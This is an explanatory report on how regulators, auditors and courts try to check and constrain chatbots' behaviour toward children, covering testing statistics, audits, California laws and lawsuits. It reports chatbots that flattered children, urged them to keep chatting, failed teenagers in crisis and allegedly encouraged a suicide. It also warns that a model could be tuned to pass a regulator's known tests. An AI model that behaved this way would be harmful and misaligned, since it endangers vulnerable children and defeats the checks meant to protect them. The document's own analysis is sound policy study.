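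In September 2025, almost a year before Adam's Law, OpenAI introduced parental controls that could notify a parent when the system detected signs of acute distress. But the company was already facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and SB 243 had been before the legislature since January, so it is hard to credit either the company or the law alone. Companies were clearly first to write general rules of behaviour for their models, but they added most of their specific protections for teenagers under pressure from courts and legislators.

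A company can change its own rules at any time, and its model may not follow them. Adam's Law adds some outside pressure, because from July 2027 an operator that admits children must publish a child safety policy explaining how it meets the law's requirements. But the policy needs to give only a "high-level description", so a parent could learn from it that a company has measures against excessive flattery, but not how often its chatbot still flatters children.

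## How could a regulator check how a model behaves?

A regulator can check a setting by opening one account. If a 14-year-old's new profile is private, it is private for every 14-year-old who signs up that day, because the same code runs each time. A company that promises its chatbot won't make children feel guilty for leaving is making a claim about how often this happens. To check the claim, someone has to hold many conversations with the chatbot and count the failures.

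### Why one good reply proves little

A language model writes a reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. The same question can therefore get a careful answer one time and a careless one the next.

A model's answer depends partly on the earlier messages in the conversation, so a tester who asks about painkillers in a fresh chat learns little about how the model would answer after 40 messages in which the user expresses despair. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

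Even a thorough test can go out of date. In *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot's responses to a crisis may change with each update. They want independent testers to repeat standard crisis scenarios after every major change, and regulators to set explicit failure thresholds. Most current chatbot laws instead require notices and written protocols, which the researchers think could become "safety theatre".

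### Posing as a teenager in crisis

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*. They chose 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants, and left out those built for pornography or mental health care. One researcher posed in turn as a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one using drugs or alcohol. The researcher had one conversation per scenario with each chatbot, 75 in all, using standardised prompts from medical teaching cases. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

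| Failure | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the top rating for clinical appropriateness | 35 (78%) | 5 (17%) |
| Did not recognise that the teenager needed further help | 27 (60%) | 3 (10%) |
| Did not refer the teenager to a specific service | 40 (89%) | 8 (27%) |

The difference between the two types is far too large to be chance. All ten general assistants had a published policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions, so the companion companies may have done less work. The rates may no longer hold, because the conversations took place by mid-2025, before California's crisis protocol rules took effect, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

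The study also provides little evidence about any single chatbot, because each had only three conversations. A chatbot that responded well in all three could still have a true failure rate as high as 63% in such conversations.

### What 300 clean conversations show

Suppose a regulator holds 300 independent test conversations with a chatbot and finds no failures. If the chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number of tests with no failures, the regulator can estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of tests.

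A rate of 1% sounds low, but a popular service might hold ten million conversations a day:

| Clean test conversations | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6.3 million |
| 30 | 10% | 1 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The true failure rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish a very safe chatbot from one that fails 100,000 times a day. Whether that matters depends on the type of failure. A regulator could accept 100,000 replies that overpraise children's poems, but not 100,000 that help a child hide an overdose.

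To rule out more than 100 failures a day, the regulator would need to check 300,000 conversations and find no failures. At two minutes each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person working full time. Software can read them faster, but it also makes mistakes. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study of moderation systems in which the best one missed about a third of the risky conversations between young people and AI. If a regulator's software missed a third of failures, finding none in 300 conversations would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.5%.

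The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each and the prompt largely determines the outcome, the 300 transcripts provide little more information than 30 independent conversations would.

Test conversations must also resemble real use. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations last for hours. A random sample of 300 would include about six of these. If the chatbot failed in one in five long conversations, there would still be a 26% chance of finding no failures in those six. A regulator worried about long conversations should therefore test several hundred separately, although they are the slowest and most expensive to run.

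Some tests are illegal without special permission, because a tester who gets a model to produce a child sexual abuse image has created that image. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thinks stronger legal powers are needed for this kind of testing.

### What 1,331 incidents add

Testing a sample can only reveal the failures that testers thought to look for. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest from two smaller public databases. The researchers included an incident if AI played a material part, it affected someone under 18, and the report gave enough detail to classify it.

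Two team members independently classified each incident and then settled their disagreements. They recorded the main harm to the individual child, the main harm to society, and one primary failure, meaning the most direct reason things went wrong.

Harms to children's dignity or identity were the most common type, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harms, with 409. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, a third of the total, while 79 involved compulsive use and 69 involved self-harm.

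The researchers put the failures into four groups. The largest, with 779 incidents (59%), involved how people or organisations deployed and governed a system, for example by releasing it in a setting where it wasn't suitable for children. Misuse caused 297 incidents (22%). Technical failures of the model caused 196 (15%), and the AI made something up in only 47 of those. The other 59 concerned privacy and data.

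Companies mostly test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Jiao and colleagues argue that benchmarks miss much of what harms children, and describe three cases. In the first, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls in their school. A test would only have confirmed that the app did what it was built to do. In the second, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. A benchmark that scores one reply at a time can pass every message in a conversation like that. In the third, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector made an ordinary mistake, but nobody had to confirm the alert before the police acted on it.

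The 15% figure for technical failures probably understates how much a regulator could learn from testing a model. The researchers put "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design" in the deployment group, but a tester can often observe it in what a chatbot says. Moving those 146 incidents would raise the model's share to 26%. They also classified Snapchat's My AI discussing unsuitable topics with 13-year-olds as a failure of context, but a few test conversations could reveal it. Their evidence supports testing whole products, with realistic ages and long conversations, more than it supports giving up on tests of behaviour.

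The counts measure what people report, not how often children are harmed. Most of the reports are in English, and the news covers a fake nude picture at a school but not a child's slow withdrawal from her friends. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 79 incidents of compulsive use about how common it is. One product can also generate many reports. The two coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional.

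### Safeguards that few people have tested

Because benchmarks miss so much, it matters whether researchers have tested the safeguards themselves. Saha and colleagues looked for such tests in 100 studies of young people and AI published between 2019 and 2026. For each safeguard, they recorded whether someone had proposed, built or evaluated it.

Safeguards for most of the risks existed only as proposals. Researchers had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. Suppose a filter recognises 95% of messages about self-harm in a test set. That doesn't show whether children who use the filtered chatbot get help sooner or just learn to phrase things differently.

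The review covered computing conferences and journals, so it would have missed the paediatricians' test and anything else in a medical journal. There may be somewhat more relevant work than it found. But the researchers also screened 379 papers from one leading security conference and found only one that met the criteria, which is odd because the conference's contributors specialise in breaking other people's systems.

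A regulator that wanted to set a test for chatbots now would therefore have few proven ones to choose from. It could adapt the paediatricians' scenarios quite easily, but no comparable standard test exists for dependence that builds up over three months.

### Who should do the checking

Product safety law offers three main approaches to testing, which differ in who produces the evidence and whether anyone checks it before the product goes on sale.

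| | Self-declaration | Independent audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Air fryers | Large platforms under the Digital Services Act | Medicines |
| Who judges the product | The company | An auditor, whom the company usually pays | The regulator |
| When outsiders look | After a complaint or spot check | On a schedule, often yearly | Before anyone can buy it |
| What happens when the model changes | The company updates its file | The change may wait for the next audit | The company may need a new approval |

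A company that sells air fryers in Britain compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product meets the safety rules and puts a mark on the product. No official has to inspect the air fryer before it goes on sale. This works fairly well because the technical standards are precise and every air fryer of the same model is made the same way. If one catches fire, an inspector can ask for the file and test another from the same batch.

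Chatbots don't yet have standards that a company could declare it meets, and the company can change every copy of its chatbot overnight. Online platforms that assessed their own risks mostly rated them low, based on little evidence. Self-declaration might still suit simple duties, such as showing a notice every three hours, because anyone with a timer can detect a false declaration.

Independent testing before sale is another option, between self-declaration and audit. In the US, a company that makes children's pyjamas must have an independent laboratory test them for flammability before certifying them for sale. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, complains that the safety of chatbots gets less attention than that of pyjamas. Common Sense Media, the charity behind the article, has set up the Youth AI Safety Institute to test chatbots the way crash tests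 check cars. The institute's tests are useful, but a company can keep selling a chatbot that fails them.

### What auditors see

The EU has the most experience of auditing online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

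The first reports came out in late 2024, and several large platforms received negative opinions. A platform could receive one over a gap in its advertising archive, even if it passed on most other duties. Auditors were most useful on specific duties, such as maintaining that archive. On vaguer duties, such as acting "diligently" or in a "timely" way, they often used definitions that the company had supplied. Some declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so their reports were least informative about the questions most in dispute.

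Another concern is that platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The law limits this conflict of interest. It bars firms from auditing a platform if they have sold the company related consulting services in the previous 12 months, bans fees that depend on the result, and limits a firm to ten consecutive years with the same client. But EY, which carried out the first audits for Meta and Google, also audits both companies' financial accounts. This is legal and doesn't show that EY went easy on either company, but a harsh report could put a much larger contract at risk. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditor itself and charging the platform.

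California will soon apply the same idea to companion chatbots. Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*), requires operators to have an independent child safety audit by January 2029. Most of the duties that the audit covers start in July 2027, so a chatbot could operate under them for 18 months before an auditor checks it. By mid-September, Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, including this one (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

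The bill, as reproduced by GovBuddy, defines the audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs to comply with the law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company has a policy against excessive flattery, a team responsible for it and a log of meetings, without finding out how often the chatbot flatters children. A more demanding auditor could treat the company's tests as part of its controls, rerun a random sample of them and add some that the company hasn't seen.

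How much a regulator can learn about a model's behaviour from an audit depends on what the auditing rules require. Under an earlier draft described by the California Legislature, the state's attorney general would have until January 2028 to set standards for auditors' independence and qualifications and for the contents of their reports. If those rules required a minimum number of test conversations, the regulator would learn much more.

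According to the California State Assembly, the American Innovators Network objected that the bill would place disproportionate costs on start-ups. The objection is reasonable, since a $100,000 audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. But a start-up's chatbot can harm a child as badly as a large company's, and in the paediatricians' test the less popular companions did much worse than the big general assistants. A regulator could run a shared set of tests for small companies, which would be cheaper than making each one hire an auditor.

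### The case for approval before release

An audit usually finds a problem after people have been using the product for months. A medicines regulator instead makes the company show that a drug is safe and effective before anyone can buy it. If the evidence is poor, the public has to wait for the drug while the company does more work.

In November 2026 a House of Commons committee moved some way towards a medicines-style system for AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework, including the lack of safety evidence before release, of independent verification and of any power to halt a release. Filling those three gaps would give Britain most of what it needs for such a system.

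AISI tests many frontier models before release, but only because companies cooperate. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee AISI access to a new model, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. Suppose AISI found that a new model encouraged suicidal teenagers in one out of every 50 long conversations, and the company thought this was acceptable. Under the current arrangement, the company could still release the model.

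The committee also worries about models that anyone can download. A company can repair a chatbot on its own servers within hours, but not the copies on other people's computers. For these models, a check before release may be the only one the company can't avoid.

### The case against it

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory independent testing on BBC television in December. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to models developed overseas. Frontier development is concentrated in the US and China, and a company there might decide that the British market isn't worth the delay testing would cause. The worry is reasonable, but companies that leave a market don't always stay away. ChatGPT quickly returned to Italy in 2023.

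Speed is a harder problem. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. A drug stays the same after approval, but a chatbot company might replace its model three times in those ten months. Requiring approval for every change would leave users with older models, including ones with known faults, while exempting small changes would lead companies to describe most changes as small. A rule could instead require a fixed set of automated tests for every update and keep full approval for new models.

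The FDA also approves a drug for a particular condition and dose. A general model isn't made for one particular use, so it is unclear what a regulator would be approving. Approval makes more sense for a defined product, such as a companion chatbot for under-18s, than for the model it runs on.

Regulators have some experience of this with mental health software. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes what happened to Woebot, a therapy chatbot once available in more than 120 countries. Woebot chose its replies using simple rules, so it was much more predictable than a modern chatbot. It shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it. Other companies had applied to the FDA earlier with mental health products that didn't use AI, including games designed to treat ADHD, and most went bankrupt during the process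 or soon afterwards.

This is the best evidence against approval, although part of it supports a stricter rule. Woebot also lost out to newer chatbots that never sought approval. Requiring every competitor to get approval would have removed that disadvantage but would not have helped the FDA decide what to test.

Approval can also give false confidence. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test and cut pollution during it. A chatbot company that knew the regulator's scenarios in advance could similarly tune its model to them, even unintentionally. AISI warns that checks before release can't fully prevent people from misusing models to make child abuse images, because offenders keep trying new methods afterwards.

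Even medicines regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Doctors and patients report side effects for years, and the regulator can withdraw the drug. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) applies a similar public health approach to companion chatbots. Jiao and colleagues found no mandatory channel for reporting AI incidents that involve children. They suggest adding details such as the child's age band to the reports that the EU's AI Act already requires for high-risk systems. The Commons committee wants mandatory incident reporting too.

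Reports would work particularly well with online chatbots, because a company can easily withdraw an update. If several hospitals reported that a chatbot had begun giving suicidal teenagers worse advice after Tuesday's update, the regulator could order the company to restore Monday's version while it investigated.

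## How have courts treated these laws, and what have lawsuits changed?

A rule usually has to survive a lawsuit before an American regulator can test a chatbot against it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech or forcing anyone to speak, and it protects companies as well as people. Technology companies have used it to challenge children's online safety laws in many states. Families have also sued companies whose products they blame for harming their children.

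### Four rulings on one code

California's legislature unanimously passed its version of the UK's Children's Code in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the code took effect. According to *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), a trial judge blocked the whole code twice, and each time the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, narrowed her order. All four rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which stop a state from enforcing a law while the case continues. To get one, a challenger has to show only that it will probably win, so none of the rulings is final.

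The trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, granted the first injunction in 2023. She found that the code's limits on children's data restricted the availability of information, and that its risk assessments forced companies to give the state their views on harm to children. The code gave companies that had substantially complied with the assessment duties 90 days to fix other violations before the state could sue. Freeman concluded that the rest of the code couldn't work as the legislature had intended without the assessments, so she blocked all of it.

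In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction only as it applied to the assessments and the provisions tied to them. The assessments required a company, before launching a feature that children were likely to use, to record whether its design could expose them to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and then to make a plan, with a timetable, to reduce the risk. The court held that this probably compelled speech, even if only the attorney general read the assessment, because the company had to give an opinion on a controversial subject. The court also said the duty made companies act as censors for the state.

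California replied that a company could assess the risk without deciding which content was harmful. The court answered with the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material about them because the service profiled her. The company can't tell whether this is a risk until it decides which material on eating disorders harms children.

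The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass in US free speech law, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. It thought California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught families to use them, or relied on existing criminal law. These alternatives would restrict less speech but would probably protect fewer children, because few parents use optional controls.

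The Ninth Circuit sent the rest of the code back to Freeman. The Supreme Court had recently insisted that anyone seeking to block a whole law in advance must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In 2025 NetChoice therefore argued more broadly that a company could not work out whether its service was "likely to be accessed by children" without examining the service's content, and that this made every duty in the code depend on content. Freeman agreed and blocked the code again.

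In March 2026 Smith's court rejected that argument. Any one of six indicators can bring a service under the code, and some depend only on how many young users it has, so a ride-hailing or ticketing app could be covered without anyone looking at what it publishes. This was probably the most useful part of the ruling for other states, because many child safety laws use a similar test for coverage. The court also lifted the injunction on age estimation, partly because a company can avoid estimating ages by giving every user the children's protections.

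It may be less useful for laws on companion chatbots. Smith distinguished California's code from laws in six other states, where trial judges had objected to definitions that singled out social media or social interaction. A law that covers chatbots able to meet a user's social needs, but exempts those used only for customer service, somewhat resembles the laws that failed. However, the Ninth Circuit has refused to treat another California law as content-based merely because it focuses on social media.

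The code's limits on data use and manipulative design stayed blocked because the court found them too vague. They banned uses of data that were "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing, but a company could not tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings counted. They allowed some exceptions in the "best interests of children", a phrase the UK's code is also built on. The court accepted that this phrase is clear enough in a custody case, where a judge hears evidence about one child, but a company has to apply it in advance to every child who might use a feature.

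The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned after the ruling that the code might remain unenforced for some time, because California had agreed to a temporary stay during an earlier round of the case.

### What replaced the code

California gave up on the old text instead. AB 2246, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, repeals the code and puts a new version in its place from January 2027. Dinzeo (2026), in *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push*, describes legislators applying the lessons of years of litigation. The new act keeps the six indicators of coverage, the high-privacy defaults, the limits on location tracking, and the choice between estimating ages and protecting everyone. The main changes, based on the bill text published by CalMatters (2026), are these:

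| | 2022 code | AB 2246 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before launch, with a plan to reduce each risk | None |
| Duty to prevent harm | No use of data that is "materially detrimental" to a child | Reasonable steps against four kinds of harm, including severe, foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child" |
| Exceptions to the ban on default profiling | Needed for the service, or in children's best interests | Needed for the service, or for a child's safety, privacy or education |
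| Manipulative design | None that extracts extra data, weakens privacy or harms wellbeing | None that extracts extra data or weakens privacy |
| Company's own published policies | Must enforce them | Must state them clearly |
| Maximum penalty per child | $2,500 if negligent, $7,500 if intentional | $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

Both versions also require safeguards before a company can use an exception for profiling. An earlier draft of AB 2246 had no exceptions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), industry groups objected that platforms use personalisation to keep harmful material away from teenagers, and the final act partly reflects this objection.

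The Ninth Circuit objected, among other things, that a company could be liable whenever any single child reacted badly. The phrase "a reasonable child" addresses that objection. But what counts as "severe" psychological harm is still open to argument, and no court has yet ruled on it.

The act also bars courts from reading the duty as requiring companies to screen third-party content or "to restrict lawful speech". The limit on screening third-party content doesn't help a chatbot company much, because the company's own model writes the replies, but the limit on restricting speech might help a great deal if courts decide that those replies are speech.

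### Rewording a risk assessment

California dropped risk assessments altogether, although the 2024 ruling did not require it to. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a state could require narrower assessments of design features that extend children's use of a product, or of the collection of their sensitive data. It saw no similar problem with a state privacy rule that makes large companies report how many deletion requests they receive. It also rejected a suggestion that its decision threatened risk assessments in general. This mattered beyond California because 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws then required such assessments for some uses of data, according to Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024).

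Whether an assessment requirement survives in court therefore depends largely on what the company must report. Suppose a state wants to know how a companion chatbot affects children. If it asks whether the chatbot could expose them to harmful ideas about their bodies, it will probably lose, because the company has to decide which ideas are harmful. It has a much better chance if it asks how many unprompted messages the chatbot sends to children after midnight, because the company can answer with a number, without judging the messages' content.

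The goodbye test, which counts how often a chatbot urges a child to stay, falls between these examples. The result is a number, but someone has to read each reply and decide whether it counts. The state would do better to define the behaviour in words that two independent readers would apply the same way than to ask the company for its opinion on manipulation.

Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, also reads the decisions as guidance for legislators, though she filed a brief in support of the code. Following this guidance by asking narrower questions makes a law safer in court, but those questions uncover only the risks that the legislature already knew about.

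### Age checks for sexual material

US courts have become more willing to accept rules based on content mainly when the rules cover sexual material. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In 2004 it had applied strict scrutiny to a federal law with a similar aim and kept it blocked. This time it used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that states may already keep such material from children, so an age check burdens adults only incidentally.

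As Smith's opinion notes, the Supreme Court also held in *Paxton* that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". The case concerned only speech that is obscene for minors, which roughly means explicit sexual material with no serious value for them. A chatbot that writes pornography on request probably produces such speech, but one that discusses suicide or plays a chaste, jealous boyfriend does not. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and *Paxton* left that decision in place.

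A state that required an age check for a whole companion app could therefore rely on *Paxton* only for the app's sexual content. Its case would be stronger if the law let users skip the check by accepting a version without the risky features.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway issued the first prominent ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She did let the company assert its users' own right to receive information.

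Conway declined to end the case early, but she did not rule that chatbots have no protection. Her doubt makes sense if speech requires someone who means to say something, since nobody at Character.AI chose the sentences that Sewell read. But readers can learn from a text regardless of who or what wrote it. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, most people would see a free speech problem whether or not the model meant what it wrote.

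A later decision on social media feeds may offer a way to divide the question. In August 2026 Judge Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block a California law that stops platforms from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. He found that Meta, TikTok and Google had not shown that these feeds expressed anything. He reasoned that their algorithms predict what will hold a user's attention, so showing someone cat videos does not express an opinion about cats. He distinguished this from content moderation, where people write the rules and make moral judgments about what to exclude.

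On this reasoning, a company's written principles for its model look like moderation rules, and a law that overrode them would raise free speech concerns. A habit of prolonging conversations, learned because training rewarded engagement, looks more like the feed. The comparison is imperfect because a feed arranges other people's posts, while a chatbot writes new sentences. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they enjoy.

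In early November the same three companies sued again, this time over AB 1709, a new California law against addictive features for young users (EPIC, *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*). EPIC is a privacy group that filed a brief on California's side in the feeds case. Lecher (2026), in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*, reports that the companies want a federal court to block the law before it takes effect in January.

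If courts decide that chatbot replies are speech, some of the new chatbot laws will be more vulnerable than others. Courts are lenient about compulsory statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", so a notice that the user is talking to an AI should be fairly safe. Health warnings are legally riskier. From January, California will require social media platforms to tell young users that social media "has not been proven safe". NetChoice argues that this makes platforms a mouthpiece for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announces a similar challenge to New York's warnings.

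Rules against flattery or simulated romance would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because whether they apply depends on what the chatbot says. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a separate case about the feeds law, the Ninth Circuit treated even a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors as content-based, and held that it probably failed strict scrutiny. By that reasoning, a ban on excessive praise would also be hard to defend.

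A state could reply that some chatbot behaviour is misleading commercial speech, which the Constitution does not protect. This argument might work against a chatbot that claims to be human to sell a subscription, but it is less likely to cover one that praises a child's poem too warmly.

### The limits of Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, is the technology industry's other main defence. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

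Section 230's immunity doesn't extend to information that the service helped to create. A chatbot's reply is new text produced by the company's own model, so the natural reading is that the immunity does not cover it. The two members of Congress who wrote the provision have said the same. A company might have a stronger claim to immunity when its chatbot only quotes a web page or repeats another user's character description. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, but OpenAI has raised it in a similar lawsuit.

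A company that uses both defences risks contradicting itself. It has to argue under Section 230 that the model's replies came from somebody else, but for its First Amendment defence it would like to call them its own expression.

### Speech law outside the US

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, protects free expression but lets governments restrict it by law where necessary and proportionate, for example to protect health or the rights of others. A European court would weigh a child's interests against those of the company and its users, without presuming, as American courts do, that a rule based on content is invalid. This is why the Online Safety Act can make companies assess which content harms children, the task the Ninth Circuit objected to in California's code. European law still requires restrictions to be clear enough for people to foresee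 their effect, so a very vague duty could fail there too.

Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech, but the High Court recognises an implied freedom of political communication. This limits what parliament can do but doesn't give individuals a right. A rule against making a 12-year-old feel guilty for logging off would hardly restrict that freedom, although a broad duty that led chatbots to avoid election questions might.

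A company that sells one chatbot worldwide could therefore face a duty in the UK or Australia that a US court would block. It might apply the stricter rule everywhere to save money, or keep a separate US version.

### Suing over a defective design

Garcia's lawsuit, filed in October 2024, claimed wrongful death, negligence and product liability. Her lawyers argued that Character.AI was a defective product because it had no effective age check, let characters pass as real people and drew children into sexual conversations. Conway accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying a component of the product. That part of the ruling could matter to any company that provides the model behind another firm's app.

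Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already changed its product by then. Around the day Garcia sued, it announced suicide warnings and reminders about time spent on the service. It introduced a separate model for teenagers two months later, and in November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for under-18s.

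In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. They claim OpenAI designed the model to build dependence, through features such as memory and constant agreement, and failed to warn users of the danger. They also say its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation. If true, this would be a clear design failure, because the company would have built a detector without connecting it to anything that could protect him.

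OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was still pending when Character.AI settled. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued and began rolling out age prediction the following January.

The social media trials tested a similar theory before a jury. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman claimed that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child through features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had ruled out strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, so the woman had to show that the companies were negligent. In March 2026 the jury found against Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, and awarded her $6 million. That month a New Mexico jury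 also ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a consumer protection case about children's safety.

Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June. According to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), she held that Section 230 does not address their design choices and noted that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Meta expects to win on appeal. The Los Angeles jury awarded money but could not order a redesign, so the verdict itself changed neither product. Instagram had moved teenagers to more restricted accounts in September 2024, while thousands of similar claims were pending, but Congress was also considering a child safety bill.

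Kuhl's jury instruction would be hard to use in a chatbot case. Endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts say, but jurors in *Raine* would have little left to consider if they had to ignore what ChatGPT wrote. Families who sue chatbot companies may still need to separate design from content to overcome a First Amendment defense, even if they don't need to do so to overcome Section 230.

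### New rights to sue

Legislators have begun to make these cases easier to bring. Under SB 243, anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who shows that the operator had no crisis protocol doesn't also have to prove that the product was defective.

Adam's Law is more restrictive. Orrick notes that to sue, a child must have suffered actual harm, meaning a financial loss of more than $1,000 or "serious emotional distress". A girl who gradually lost touch with her friends might not qualify. Public prosecutors can also bring cases, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Only public prosecutors and the attorney general can enforce AB 2246, but it lets children cancel contracts, including terms of service, that a design feature led them to accept. Terms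 of service often require private arbitration, so cancelling them could help a child get an ordinary lawsuit into court.

Australians will be able to sue under the Digital Duty of Care Act, but their courts usually make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs. This may deter families from suing a large company unless a law firm or funder takes on that risk.

### Did lawsuits do more than regulation?

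In his study of changes from 2024 to 2026, Wood suggested that litigation had done more than regulation to drive safety changes at AI companies. The timing partly supports this. Character.AI's first safeguards and OpenAI's parental controls each followed a death and a lawsuit, and both came before any US state law on companion chatbots was in force. Few regulators had clear powers over chatbots then, but grieving parents could already sue under ordinary negligence law.

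The evidence that lawsuits caused the largest change is weaker. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it cited questions from regulators as well as news reports. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it in September 2025, and California's governor had signed SB 243 in October. Bad publicity also coincided with each lawsuit and might have forced some of the changes even if nobody had sued. Lawsuits were probably the main cause of the early safeguards and one of several causes of the later ones.

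Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, such as the Meta memo about the incentive not to know users' ages. Those documents can help regulators and legislators long after the case ends.

But a lawsuit usually starts after someone has been hurt. It also needs an identifiable victim and evidence linking the harm to the product. The Raines had their son's conversations with ChatGPT, which is much better evidence than most families have. Parents whose child became more withdrawn over two years would struggle to show what caused it, and a person harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot might never learn that a chatbot was involved.

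Private settlements limit what other companies and families can learn. Because Garcia settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling on speech, and no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective. The public can't check whether the agreement required further safety measures.

A single award can also be too small to matter to a large company. Meta's share of the Los Angeles award was about $4.2 million, which it earns in roughly 11 minutes. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each won the same total award, the companies would owe $12 billion, and a redesign would look cheap by comparison. That threat depends on the verdict surviving appeal and on families being willing to spend years in court.

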